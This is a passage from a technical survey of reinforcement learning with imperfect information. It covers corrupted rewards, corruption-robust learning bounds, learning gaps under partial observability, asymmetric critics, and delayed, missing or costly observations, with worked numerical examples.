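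They also prove that no agent can solve the problem in general. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that any corruption is possible. For every environment, there is then a mirror image in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and a different corruption produces exactly the same observed rewards. The agent can't tell the two apart, so it behaves identically in both, and its true rewards over t steps add up to t. If it earns 70 out of 100 in one, it earns 30 in the other. It follows that

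worst-case regret of any agent ≥ ½ × worst-case regret of the worst agent

Regret is the total true reward that the agent loses compared with the best policy for that environment.

Limiting the number of corrupt states does not by itself prevent high loss. Everitt and colleagues construct problems with n states that might be corrupt, of which at most two are, where the agent can move anywhere and most states have a decent reward. The average loss per step can approach 1 − 1/n, or 0.96 for 25 states. This holds even for an agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one, because it cannot find out which states are corrupt.

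Independent sources of evidence do solve the problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state, so it has nothing to check the faulty shower sensor against. If the agent can also learn about the shower elsewhere, for example by asking a person in the kitchen, it can compare the reports. If at most q states are corrupt, reports from more than 2q different states are enough, because most of them must be correct. One report from a state known not to be corrupt is also enough.

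Without such evidence, an agent can reduce the damage by optimising less hard. A quantilising agent picks at random from all the states whose observed reward is above some threshold, and stays there. If at most q of the S states are corrupt, high rewards are common and the agent can stay wherever it likes, a suitable threshold keeps its average loss per step below

1 − (1 − √(q/S))²

When 0.1% of states are corrupt, this is about 0.06. In the grid experiment, where high rewards were rare, quantilising agents earned a true reward between 0.05 and 0.38 with one goal, depending on the threshold, and between 0.67 and 0.77 with four. The one-goal results are hard to interpret because all three thresholds select the same two squares and should have led to similar rewards. Still, every quantilising agent earned several times as much true reward as Q-learning.

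### Losses that grow with the amount of corruption

If most of the training data are sound, an agent can be designed to tolerate the rest. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) studies an agent that learns over many episodes of H steps each. In C of the episodes, an adversary chooses the rewards and transitions. The agent doesn't know C or which episodes are affected.

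Corruption at the start does the most damage to standard algorithms, because that is when they do most of their exploring. An agent that sees a good action fail in its first few episodes may hardly try it again. Lykouris and colleagues run several learners side by side, some quick to draw conclusions and others slower but more tolerant of corruption, and let the tolerant ones correct the quick ones. For S states, A actions and T steps in total, their regret is at most

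(C + 1) × [ min(√(SAT), G) + AS(C + S) ]

multiplied by logarithmic factors and a power of H. G is smaller when the best action in each state is clearly better than the others.

If C stays fixed, the total loss grows no faster than √T, so the average loss per step shrinks to zero. Training for a hundred times as long reduces the bound on the average loss by a factor of about ten. But C multiplies the whole expression, and part of it grows with C². For 10 states, 4 actions and 100,000 episodes of 10 steps, with the omitted factors set to 1 and √(SAT) used for the minimum, the guarantee exceeds the largest possible loss once about 95 episodes, or roughly 0.1%, are corrupt. The omitted factors are larger than 1, so the guarantee becomes uninformative at even fewer corrupt episodes.

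These results apply only partly to faulty sensors. In this model, the agent sees the true state, and the environment behaves differently in the corrupt episodes. A false reading of the next state would spoil the training data in the same way, but it would also mislead the agent when it chooses its next action, an effect the bound doesn't cover.

Later papers refine both the bound and the measure of corruption. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) measures corruption by how far it can shift a one-step prediction of value, so a slightly altered episode counts for less than a heavily altered one. In *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Chen, Du and Jamieson prove a bound that grows with the square of the corruption and leave open whether linear growth is achievable.

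*Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) gives a bound in which corruption does much less damage:

regret ≲ U + √(U × C) + (a term that does not depend on C), with U = H⁴S²A log²(T) / Δ

In this formula, C is the amount of corruption, T is the number of episodes, and Δ is the smallest gap in value between a best action and a worse one. If U is 100, a hundredfold increase in C, from 100 to 10,000, raises the sum of the limit's first two terms from 200 to 1,100, a factor of only 5.5. But U can be very large, especially if episodes are long or two actions are almost equally good.

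No such guarantee holds if an adversary can change the transitions in every episode. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026) reviews known results for this case. Even if the agent receives full information after each episode, making its average loss shrink towards zero is computationally hard. The lowest regret that any algorithm can guarantee over K episodes, measured against the best policy with memory, is of the order of √((SA)ᴴK). With S = 10 states, A = 4 actions and H = 10 steps per episode, (SA)ᴴ is 40¹⁰, so the agent would need about 10¹⁶ episodes before this guarantee became meaningful.

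## Why learning can miss a good policy that the agent could represent

An agent with poor observations can fall short because no policy based on them is good, or because learning fails to find a good one. The policy-class gap is the difference in performance between the best policy with full information and the best policy the agent can represent. The learning gap is the difference in performance between the best policy the agent can represent and the one it learns. The repair example had a learning gap when a repair cost 1.3, because two of the agents learned to repair a machine that was cheaper to leave broken.

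In most problems nobody can calculate either gap, so researchers see a poor result without knowing its cause. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (Gözel, 2026) analyses a control problem simple enough for both gaps to be calculated. The policy-class gap is 10.4% and the learning gap is 35%.

### A boat in a hidden current

The problem is like keeping a boat at a fixed point in a current. The agent observes the boat's displacement v exactly and chooses a thrust u, but it can't observe the current z. The displacement changes at the rate z + u. The current varies at random, typically persists for about one unit of time, and responds slightly to the displacement. The agent measures the displacement and sets the thrust 20 times per unit of time. It incurs a penalty at the rate v² + u², for both being off the point and using the engine.

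The memoryless policies here have the form u = −kv, where the gain k sets how hard the boat pushes back.

| Controller | Gain | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal, estimates the current from all past readings | – | 0.1989 |
| Best memoryless policy | 1.65 | 0.2196 |
| Where learning comes to rest | 24.8 | 0.2964 |

The learner is an actor-critic method. The actor is the policy, which chooses actions, and the critic estimates the values that the actor uses to evaluate them. The critic bootstraps after a single step, and its estimate is a quadratic function of v. The true value functions in this problem are also quadratic, so any error must come from what the critic can't observe.

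### How the critic misleads the actor

At the best gain, the thrust alone would remove about 8% (1.65 × 0.05) of the displacement at each step. But the boat is usually off to one side because the current is pushing it that way, and the current restores nearly all the displacement that the thrust removes. Gözel's equations imply that the displacement shrinks by only 0.43% per step on average.

From one reading to the next, a displacement therefore looks almost permanent. In fact it lasts only as long as the current that causes it, but the critic has no term for a current. Bootstrapping treats the next reading as a complete description of the situation, so the critic in effect assumes that the displacement will go on shrinking by 0.43% per step. One step at displacement v costs (1 + 1.65²) × 0.05 × v², or about 0.186v². With a discount factor of 0.9975 per step, the total is

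0.186v² / (1 − 0.9975 × 0.99566²) ≈ 16.7v²

The coefficient of v² is the curvature of the value estimate, which sets how steeply the expected future cost rises as the boat moves away from its point. Gözel gives the true curvature as 1.11. That is about right if the boat moves while the current stays as it was, which is what happens when the agent acts. (Averaged over the currents that usually accompany a given displacement, the paper's equations give roughly 3, so "fifteen-fold" overstates the error on that measure.)

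The actor's update balances the penalty for extra thrust against the benefit of a smaller displacement. When readings are frequent, the average update raises the gain as long as the critic's curvature exceeds the gain. At the best gain, 1.65, the curvature is 16.7, so the update still raises the gain. But the estimated curvature also rises with the gain, because stronger thrust increases the penalty for each displacement. Gözel proves that in continuous time the average update would keep raising the gain forever.

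With 20 readings per unit of time, the average update does balance at a gain of 24.8. Each thrust then removes 124% of the displacement, so the boat overshoots and successive readings finally become less alike. The boat hardly moves from its point, and nearly all of the cost is engine power used to cancel the current.

Observing more often would not help this learner. As the interval between readings shrinks, each halving roughly doubles the gain at which learning settles, and the cost approaches 0.3, the average square of the current. If the critic could also observe the current, the actor's gain would stay at 1.65, so the hidden variable causes the error.

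### Looking further ahead before bootstrapping

The critic's error comes from using its own estimate after one step. An agent can instead add up the rewards or costs it observes over many steps and use an estimate only for what comes later. A common method averages the return estimates from different numbers of steps, with weights set by a parameter λ between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the λ in memory traces). With λ = 0 the agent bootstraps after one step, and with λ = 1 it uses the full observed return.

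Gözel calculates where the average update comes to rest for each λ. The step counts in the table include the effect of discounting.

| λ | Average steps before bootstrapping | Cost at rest | Excess over best memoryless policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2964 | 35% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.2921 | 33% |
| 0.9854 | 59 | 0.258 | 17% |
| 0.99 | 80 | 0.2229 | 1.5% |
| 0.999 | 286 | 0.2198 | 0.1% |

Looking ahead ten steps is hardly better than looking ahead one, because the current lasts about 20 steps and has barely changed after ten. The learning gap closes once the lookahead covers a few lifetimes of the current. No single value of λ is safe in every environment. At λ = 0.97, the excess cost is 29.6% with this current but only 3.9% with one that fades twice as fast. Longer lookahead also makes value estimates noisier, and bootstrapping exists partly to reduce that noise.

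The same effect appears outside control theory. In the corridor problem, a sign at the start shows which way to turn at the far end. Suppose the agent always turns left, earns 1 if that is correct and 0 otherwise, and doesn't discount. With full returns, it learns that the "left" sign is worth 1 and the "right" sign is worth 0. With one-step bootstrapping, it learns a value of 0.5 for both signs, even though it observes them correctly, because both lead to the same blank corridor square, whose value is 0.5.

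Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, turn this difference into a test for missing information. Every λ leads to the same values if the observations have the Markov property, but in a broad class of problems where they don't, two different choices of λ almost always lead to different values. The agent can measure this difference without knowing the hidden states. The test can fail when the errors cancel out. In one example, an agent sees two colours in turn and must act on whether they match, and every observation has an average value of zero whichever λ the agent uses. Adding a little random memory was usually enough for the test to detect the missing information.

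### Eligibility traces

Experiments in the 1990s showed the benefit of longer lookahead. Loch and Singh tested SARSA with eligibility traces in *Using Eligibility Traces to Find the Best Memoryless Policy* (1998). A trace records how recently the agent chose an action after an observation. It shrinks by a factor of γλ at each step, and while it lasts, each new prediction error also adjusts the estimated value of the earlier choice. An action can thus get credit for what happens well after the next observation, which may be ambiguous.

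With λ = 0.9, the method found the best memoryless policy, or a very good one, in all four problems Loch and Singh tested. In a grid where the agent could observe only the eight squares around it, the learned policy took a total of 416 steps to reach the goal from all 46 starting squares, compared with 404 with full information. A computationally intensive search guaranteed to find the best memoryless policy had found the same one. In two smaller problems, they checked every memoryless policy and confirmed that the method had found the best.

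Eligibility traces let the agent learn the best memoryless policy, but they could not overcome the limits of acting without memory. In a task where a shuttle carries supplies between two space stations, the best memoryless policy earned a reward of 1.02 per step. Letting the policy also use the previous observation raised this to 1.37, and using the previous two raised it to 1.80, about the same as the best methods that tracked a belief about the hidden state.

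The traces did not have to be long. In a follow-up, *The effect of eligibility traces on finding optimal memoryless policies*, Loch cut them off after a fixed number of steps. Without traces, SARSA missed the best known memoryless policy in three of the four problems. In a simulated office, for example, it reached the goal in 51% of trials instead of 77%. Updating only the current choice and the one before it was enough to find the best known policy in all four problems. Loch tried to construct a problem that needed longer traces and could not.

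The boat needs a lookahead of dozens of steps because its steps are very short compared with the life of the current, whereas a single move in a grid can take the agent to a square that looks different. The lookahead must last until the consequences of the hidden state become visible, and the number of steps this takes depends on how finely the designer divides time. Loch and Singh had suggested that each problem might have its own minimum λ for this reason.

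### Tests with neural networks

Gözel also trained neural-network agents with PPO on the boat problem, for 10 million steps and with five random seeds per setting. Some agents received only the latest reading, while others received the last 32, which cover 1.6 lifetimes of the current and contain enough information to estimate it.

| λ | Predicted cost at rest | One reading (median) | 32 readings (median) |
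|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2921 | 0.3175 | 0.3165 |
| 0.99 | 0.2229 | 0.2338 | 0.2265 |

Changing λ made a large difference, but stacking 32 readings made almost none. No run of either kind achieved a cost below 0.2196, the cost of the best memoryless policy. This is a worse result for the agents with 32 readings, which could have represented a policy with a cost much closer to 0.1989. The extra readings reduced their policy-class gap but increased their learning gap.

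Gözel had expected instead that the agents failed at λ = 0.9 because they stopped exploring late in training. To test this, Gözel predicted that agents with a fixed amount of exploration would keep a good policy. None of the five did, and their final costs were between 0.344 and 0.360. With the same exploration and λ = 0.99, four of five agents kept a good policy.

The result about memory is the least secure. An earlier program by Gözel, run for 4 million steps at λ = 0.9, did produce agents that used stacked readings to match the cost of the best memoryless policy. The two programs differed in how they initialised the networks, scaled the observations and set up the optimiser, and Gözel has not established which difference mattered. The experiments did not include recurrent networks.

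Other evidence suggests that agents can learn to use memory if the training method encourages it. Allen and colleagues gave recurrent PPO agents two value estimates with different λ and an extra penalty for any difference between them. To reduce the penalty, an agent has to remember whatever makes the two estimates agree. Over 30 runs per setting, these agents outperformed ordinary recurrent PPO agents in all four of their large test problems. In one, where a rover must decide which rocks to sample, the ordinary agents learned to leave at once for a reward of 10 and never did better.

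The theory behind the 35% figure describes only one linear system and the average direction of learning, and Gözel does not prove that an actual run converges to the predicted resting point. Six simple actor-critic runs that started at the best gain all moved away from it, but after 1.2 million steps they had reached only 4.82, while the average update would have taken them to 6.02. In some neural-network runs, the gain rose at first and then fell to about zero, which the theory doesn't explain.

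The resting gain also depends on details of the disturbance. Across five kinds of random current with essentially the same strength and persistence, it ranged from 8.75 to 29.88, although the cost stayed within 7% of 0.3. The size of the learning gap in other problems is therefore an open question. Results from the simulated health app suggest that the problem extends beyond the boat, since hidden information harmed the agents that bootstrapped far more than those that didn't.

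### Critics that see the state during training

An agent uses its critic only while it is learning. A simulator makes the true state available, so designers can give it to the critic while training an actor that works from observations alone. *Can Hindsight Critics Guide Delayed Actors?* (2026) notes that this is common in robotics, where the actor may have only camera images.

Replacing the critic's observations with the state can introduce a new error, because the critic needs both the state and the agent's history to predict the return. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, point out that the state determines what the environment will do next, while the history determines what the agent will do.

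One of their test problems has a fork with heaven on one side and hell on the other, and a priest elsewhere who can tell the agent which is which. Suppose heaven earns 1 and hell −1. An agent that has asked the priest always chooses correctly, so its value at the fork is 1, while an agent that hasn't asked has to guess, so its value is 0. The state (the agent's position and the location of heaven) is the same in both cases. If half the visits to the fork come after a visit to the priest, a critic given only the state learns a value of 0.5 for both, and asking the priest appears to have no benefit.

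Baisero and Amato prove that a critic that sees only the state is biased in general. If the agent has memory, the value the critic tries to learn may not be well defined, because the mix of histories that lead to a given state changes over time. The boat avoids this problem because its policy uses only the displacement, which is part of the state.

The remedy is to give the critic both the history h and the state s. For any policy, averaging its correct values over the states that are possible given the history yields exactly the value the actor needs:

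V(h) = Σₛ P(s | h) V(h, s)

The actor's average update is then correct, provided the critic's value estimates are accurate. In experiments on eight navigation tasks, with 20 runs per setting, the critic given only the state performed about as well as the best method on one task. On the other seven, it failed, settled on a poor policy or became unstable. The critic given both inputs matched or beat the alternatives on all eight tasks, and only agents trained with it learned the two heaven-and-hell tasks.

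A critic with the full history already has enough information to learn the correct values, so in principle it doesn't need the state. Baisero and Amato suggest that the state helps because it saves the critic from having to work out a useful summary of a long history. The case is different when the agent's memory has lost information. Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025), in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, compare limits on the critic's error with and without the state. Without it, the limit includes an extra term for aliasing. If the belief based on the agent's memory differs from the belief based on its full history by the same amount δ at every step, that term is

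2δ / [ (1 − γ)(1 − γᵐ) ]

Here m is the number of steps before bootstrapping, δ runs from 0 to 1, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, the term is 20,000δ for m = 1 and about 362δ for m = 80. No value can exceed 100, so the one-step limit is informative only if δ is below 0.5%, while the 80-step limit is informative even when δ is 25%. A longer lookahead shrinks the term, and giving the critic the state along with the agent's memory removes it.

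This result gives reason to expect better learning but doesn't guarantee it. It compares upper limits on average errors, for linear critics and agents with a fixed form of memory. Lambrechts and colleagues also find that another error may grow, because the critic's estimates now vary with the hidden state and the actor has to fit them using only what its memory contains. The actor still has to work without the state, so a better-informed critic doesn't reduce the policy-class gap either.

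The critic may not need the full state. Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025) prove in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* that the critic can use any extra signal that depends on the state without biasing the actor's average update. In their experiments, well-chosen partial signals did as well as the full state or better. This is useful when a laboratory can fit extra sensors for training but can't measure every variable. The signal can also be a reading that reached the actor too late to use. *Can Hindsight Critics Guide Delayed Actors?* gives the critic such readings, while the actor continues to work from delayed observations.

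## What delayed and missing observations cost

An agent whose observations arrive late must infer its current state from accurate information about the past. Suppose each reading in the corridor takes one step to arrive. If the latest reading is S1 and the agent has since stepped down, it is now in S2. If steps sometimes fail, the agent can only form a belief that assigns some probability to S1 and some to S2.

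### Acting on an old state

The standard method for handling delayed observations replaces the unseen present state with an augmented state, made up of the last state seen and every action taken since. The augmented state has the Markov property, so a problem with a constant delay becomes an ordinary MDP. *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) notes that this conversion preserves the best policy and lets designers use standard algorithms. Rewards have to arrive as late as the states, because an immediate reward could reveal something about the present state.

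The number of augmented states grows exponentially with the delay. With S states, A actions and a delay of d steps, there are S × Aᵈ augmented states. For 20 states and 5 actions, this gives 100 augmented states at a delay of one step, 12,500 at four steps and about 195 million at ten. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) describes recent methods that limit this growth by learning a compact summary of the history.

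Real delays also vary. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025) divides a delay into the time to observe the state, compute an action and apply it, and notes that long delays tend to follow one another when a network is congested. Readings can arrive out of order. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025), the reading from step 3 arrives at step 4, but the one from step 2 arrives only at step 5. That paper's agent uses readings strictly in order, so at step 4 it still acts on the state from step 1. This is simple but wastes information, because an agent that knows the state at step 3 no longer needs the state at step 2 to choose an action, by the Markov property.

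### Learning under delay is easier than planning

The number of augmented states suggests that learning under delay should take exponentially more data. Chen, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability*, prove that it does not have to. Their agent learns over K episodes of H steps, with rewards of at most 1 per step. Delays can vary at random, as long as readings arrive in order and at most one new reading arrives per step. Apart from logarithmic factors, the regret is at most a constant times

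D^(5/2) × √(H³SAK) + H⁴S²A

D is the longest delay plus one, or H if H is smaller. Regret here is the reward lost compared with the best policy that faces the same delays. The term √(H³SAK) is the regret that the best algorithms achieve without delay, so delay adds no exponential factor.

The agent avoids that factor because it doesn't have to learn about each augmented state separately. Transitions between augmented states depend only on the original one-step transitions and the distribution of delays. With 20 states and 5 actions, the agent has 100 state-action pairs to learn about, compared with 62,500 pairs of augmented state and action at a delay of four steps. Its training data are also complete, because it receives any outstanding readings once an episode is over.

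A delay of ten steps multiplies the leading term by about 400. With five actions, learning about each augmented state separately would multiply it by roughly 3,000. For delays of up to about six steps, learning separately gives the smaller factor, so the theorem helps only with longer delays. Chen and colleagues also prove that some increase is unavoidable, because any algorithm's worst-case regret grows at least in proportion to √D. The true power of D could be anywhere between 1/2 and 5/2.

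After estimating the transitions, the agent still has to compute a policy over all the augmented states. Walsh and colleagues proved in 2007 that this planning problem is NP-hard in general, even when the delay is constant. The planning step in the algorithm by Chen and colleagues can therefore take time exponential in the delay. Environments with nearly deterministic transitions are an exception, because the agent can plan as if it knew the present state.

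### How much reward a delay costs

Even a perfect learner and planner may earn less under delay than it would with current readings. Chen and colleagues bound this loss by adding up two quantities over the steps of an episode. The first is

(average over possible states of the best reward in each) − (best average reward from a single action)

The averages use the agent's belief about the present state. If the agent gives two states equal probability and a different action earns a reward of 1 in each, the first average is 1 and the second is 0.5, so the difference is 0.5. The second quantity measures how differently the best policies with and without delay move through the augmented states.

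Both quantities are zero when transitions are deterministic, because the agent can then calculate the present state exactly. A delay of any length then lowers performance only in the steps before the first reading arrives. When the belief is spread evenly over many states, the bound is large, but the actual loss can still be small if the same action is best in all of them.

The earlier example of the red and green light shows how delay and randomness combine. Suppose the light changes colour with a fixed probability at each step, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for pressing the matching button and 0 otherwise. The table gives the average reward the agent loses per step when it makes the best use of late readings.

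| Chance of a change per step | Delay of 1 step | 5 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If an agent knows how old its reading of an on-off light is, it can infer the light's current state as easily when the light changes at every step as when it never changes. But if the light has a 20% chance of changing at each step, a reading that is five steps old is hardly better than a guess.

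Chen and colleagues also measured the loss in a simulated row of 20 states where only the two middle states give a reward. When the delay increased from one step to four, the loss per episode rose from 0.002 to 0.21 in a nearly deterministic version and from 0.007 to 0.33 in a more random one. These figures fit the theory but are weak evidence for it. As the paper describes the task, the same action moves the agent towards the middle from either side, so it is the best action in every state and the agent doesn't need observations to choose it. The measured loss must come from something else, perhaps the random actions at the start of each run.

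The other example is more convincing. It has two states and two actions. The starting state is random and stays the same until step d + 1, the only step at which the agent can earn a reward. The agent earns 1 if its action at that step matches the state.

If d = 3, the reward comes at step 4. With a delay of three steps, the reading from step 1 arrives at step 4, in time for the agent to use it, and the agent always earns the full reward. With a delay of four steps, the reading arrives at step 5, so the agent has to guess at step 4 and no policy can earn more than 0.5 on average. The first three steps of delay don't reduce the reward the agent can earn, but the fourth cuts it in half. The average delay is therefore a poor predictor of lost reward, which depends on whether readings arrive before the decisions that need them.

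### Readings that never arrive

A lost reading harms learning more than a late one, because it leaves a permanent hole in the training data. Chen and colleagues model this by letting each reading, consisting of a state and its reward, arrive independently with probability at least λ. (This λ has nothing to do with the one used for bootstrapping.) The agent knows the arrival rate and receives notice of every loss. The bound on regret then contains the factor

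1 / [ −ln(1 − λ²) ], rounded up to a whole number

| Share of readings that arrive | Factor |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 100 |
| 1% | 10,000 |

The square appears because a transition links two successive states, and the agent can learn directly from it only if both readings arrive. Both arrive for a quarter of transitions when half the readings get through, and for one in a hundred when a tenth do.

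Regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so an agent would need 10,000 times as many episodes to offset a factor of 100. The bound may be pessimistic here, because estimation errors normally shrink with the square root of the amount of data, so a hundredth of the data would suggest a factor of 10 rather than 100. For arrival rates above 1 − 1/A, where A is the number of actions (80% with five actions), Chen and colleagues prove a second bound that depends less on the number of states once the agent has seen enough episodes. They suspect that the best strategies actually change at this rate.

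### When errors grow faster than readings can correct them

In the model used by Chen and colleagues, rewards and episodes are limited, so learning gets gradually harder as the arrival rate of observations falls. But an unstable system, such as a pole balanced on end, can have a sharp threshold. Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues studied this threshold in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (2004) for the Kalman filter, the standard method for tracking the belief about a linear system with Gaussian noise.

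Censi (2009), in *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations*, gives a short derivation for a system with one variable. Suppose the error of the estimate grows by a factor a at each step without a reading, and a reading brings the squared error back to about W. After j missed readings in a row, the squared error is about a²ʲW. The probability that exactly j readings have gone missing since the last arrival is λ(1 − λ)ʲ. The average squared error is therefore about

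λW × [ 1 + a²(1 − λ) + (a²(1 − λ))² + … ]

Each term is the previous one multiplied by a²(1 − λ). The sum is finite only if that factor is below 1, which means

λ > 1 − 1/a²

Random disturbances add to the error but do not change this condition. For a = 1.25, the threshold arrival rate is 1 − 1/1.5625, or 36%. At an arrival rate of 40%, the factor is 0.94, and long gaps are rare enough that the average error stays bounded. At 30%, the factor is 1.09, so as gaps get longer, the error grows faster than their probability falls, and the average error grows without limit.

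Sinopoli and colleagues report that, in a simulation with a = 1.25, raising the arrival rate from 0.3 to 0.4 reduced the error by about three orders of magnitude, although the labels on their plot give different rates. For systems with several variables, their general result gives only upper and lower bounds on the threshold. In *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, Mo and Sinopoli (2010) later computed the exact threshold for a much wider class of systems.

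No policy can avoid this threshold. The Kalman filter already gives the best estimate the readings allow. The average squared distance between the system and its target is at least that estimate's average squared error, so if the error is unbounded, the distance is too.

How bad this is depends on how the designer measures error. Censi shows that the average absolute error stays bounded under a weaker condition, λ > 1 − 1/a.

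| Error growth per step (a) | Arrival rate needed for squared error | For absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 3.9% | 2.0% |
| 1.25 | 36% | 20% |
| 2 | 75% | 50% |

With a = 1.25 and an arrival rate of 30%, the average squared error is infinite, but the average absolute error is finite. The estimate is usable most of the time, but rare long gaps between observations produce enormous errors, and squaring gives those errors more weight. A designer whose robot cannot recover from a fall may care more about how often the error exceeds some limit than about either average.

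The filter in these results takes account of which readings arrived. After a gap, its own prediction is less reliable, so it gives the next reading more weight. Sinopoli and colleagues compare it with a simpler filter that gives every arriving reading the same weight. If the designer chooses that weight assuming that all readings arrive, their formula gives a threshold of about 45% instead of 36%.

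### Announced and silent loss

Loss is announced if the agent knows that a reading is missing, and silent if an old or default value appears in its place. For example, loss is silent when a thermometer fails and returns 0, or when a camera feed freezes on its last frame. Silent loss begins as a failure of availability, but becomes a failure of integrity once the agent treats the substitute value as a real reading.

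In the light example, suppose the colour has a 10% chance of changing at each step. Pressing the matching button now earns 1, pressing the wrong one loses 4, and pressing nothing earns 0, so the agent should press only if it is more than 80% sure of the colour. A colour seen one step ago has a 90% chance of still being correct, and one seen two steps ago has an 82% chance. After three steps the chance is about 76%, so the agent should wait.

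When a reading fails to arrive, the display keeps showing the last colour. If the loss is announced, the agent has access to that colour's age and stops pressing when the colour is too old. If the loss is silent, the agent treats the colour as current and always presses.

| Share of readings that arrive | Average reward, announced loss | Average reward, silent loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
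| 50% | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 10% | 0.15 | −0.61 |

The two agents receive the same readings. At an arrival rate of 10%, the agent with announced loss still gains a little from its sensor, while the agent with silent loss would do better without one. The question-answering agent described earlier likewise did worse with misleading search results than with none. Here, a time stamp on each reading is enough to turn silent loss into announced loss. An agent that knew only the average arrival rate could at least stop pressing and earn 0.

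### Reasons for missing readings

When an agent knows that an observation is missing, the gap can be informative. *Missingness-MDPs* (Wendland, Zubia and colleagues, 2026) applies a standard statistical classification of missing data to reinforcement learning, using the example of a doctor with incomplete measurements. A reading is "missing completely at random" if the gap has nothing to do with the patient's condition, as when a thermometer is loosely attached. It is "missing at random" if the chance of a gap depends only on values the doctor can see, as when a visible temperature affects whether anyone records the heart rate. It is "missing not at random" if the chance depends on hidden values, as when the patient's temperature affects whether the temperature reading is missing.

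Suppose a value is equally likely to be x or y, and goes missing half the time when it is x but 90% of the time when it is y. By Bayes' rule, a missing value is y with probability 0.9/(0.5 + 0.9), or 64%. An agent that ignored why the value was missing would still put the probability of y at 50%.

In the first two cases, Wendland and colleagues prove that an agent can update its belief without knowing how likely gaps are, because those probabilities cancel out in Bayes' rule. The agent still needs these probabilities to plan, since the value of an action depends on what the agent can expect to observe afterwards.

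One method for choosing actions when observations are missing uses a known model of the environment and estimates the pattern of gaps from recorded data. Researchers tested it on a simulated intensive care unit and on a chase in which the prey is sometimes hidden. When the assumptions about the type of gap were correct, the method's policies approached the best possible ones as the data grew. Wrong assumptions could produce a poor model that more data did not correct. This happened in the chase when the prey's two coordinates were assumed to go missing independently, although they always went missing together.

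PPO, with or without memory, and POMCP, a planner that simulates possible futures, did much worse on both tasks. All of them found the best policy when no observations were missing, so the gaps caused their poor results. However, the comparison favours the new method because the others could learn about the environment only through simulation.

### Filling in missing readings

Most practical systems fill a gap with some value, most simply the last one received. Wang, He and Tan (2019), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs with Incomplete and Noisy Observations*, tested this on eight simulated control tasks with up to 30% of the values missing. Reusing the last value worked poorly as more values went missing. Their method learned to predict the next state and gave the policy both the predicted value and its uncertainty. It did better overall than filling in a single prediction, and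 better than recurrent networks, even though those networks trained for ten times as many steps.

The method also helped when no observations were missing. On HalfCheetah with complete observations, its best reward was 4,156, compared with 1,549 for ordinary PPO, so learning to predict the next state had benefits beyond handling gaps. On a double pendulum, every method did badly when many values were missing. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because each part of that small state is essential. The task is also unstable, so errors during a gap would grow quickly.

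*Missing Data Multiple Imputation for Tabular Q-Learning in Online RL* (Chasalow, Wu and Murphy, 2025) studies an agent that has to fill gaps in its observations while it is still learning. The agent moves around a grid of 64 squares with a goal and a pond, and observes two coordinates and a colour that signals danger. Any of the three can be missing, and when each is missing 40% of the time, 78% of observations are incomplete.

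The method keeps up to ten guesses about the present state. At each step, it updates each guess by sampling from the transitions learned so far, starting from that guess's previous state. Every guess contributes a tenth of a Q-learning update, and the agent picks one guess at random and acts as if it were the true state. When the guesses differ, the update spreads over several table entries and changes each only a little.

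Filling each gap with ten guesses worked best when many observations were missing at random, and five guesses gave most of the benefit. A single guess was slightly better than simple methods when up to 40% of observations were missing, but failed badly above that. One wrong guess makes the next more likely to be wrong, and the agent learns from these guesses as if they were real observations. This is another form of silent loss, because the agent was told the observations were missing but no longer treats them as missing.

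The alternative is to leave gaps unfilled and treat "missing" as a possible value of the state. When gaps were random, this did worse than guessing, because the added states carried no information. It did as well as making ten guesses, or better, when gaps occurred only in a foggy corner of the grid, where each item went missing half the time. The agent could then use a gap to infer that it was in the fog, whereas guessing could place it outside the fog, because most of its data came from there. These results are averages of five runs on one small grid, with each method at its best settings, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

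### Paying to observe

In many applications, the agent can decide whether to take a measurement. A farmer can test the soil and a doctor can order a blood test, but each test costs money and takes time. *To Measure or Not* (2025), which applies reinforcement learning to crop management, describes an earlier model in which the agent loses a fixed amount of reward each time it observes the complete state. It criticises a medical study for giving every measurement the same penalty, since a heart rate is far cheaper to obtain than a glucose level. *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations* (2025) treats observation with a penalty as a special case of a more general model, in which each action has some probability of revealing the state. To represent the special case, a designer replaces every action with two versions, one that reveals the state and one that doesn't, and subtracts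 the penalty from the reward of the first.

The light example shows how the penalty for looking affects how often an agent should look. The rewards are the same as in the last case, but the agent can see the colour whenever it accepts the penalty. A fresh look is worth 1 at that step, 0.5 at the next and 0.1 at the one after, for a total of 1.6. It is worth nothing after that, because the agent should stop pressing.

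| Price of a look | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Look at every step |
| 0.5 to 1.3 | Look at every second step |
| 1.3 to 1.6 | Look at every third step |
| Above 1.6 | Never look |

A look can be worth more than the largest single-step reward because the information stays useful for a while. If the light changed more often, each look would be worth less, so a smaller penalty for looking would be enough to make the agent stop.

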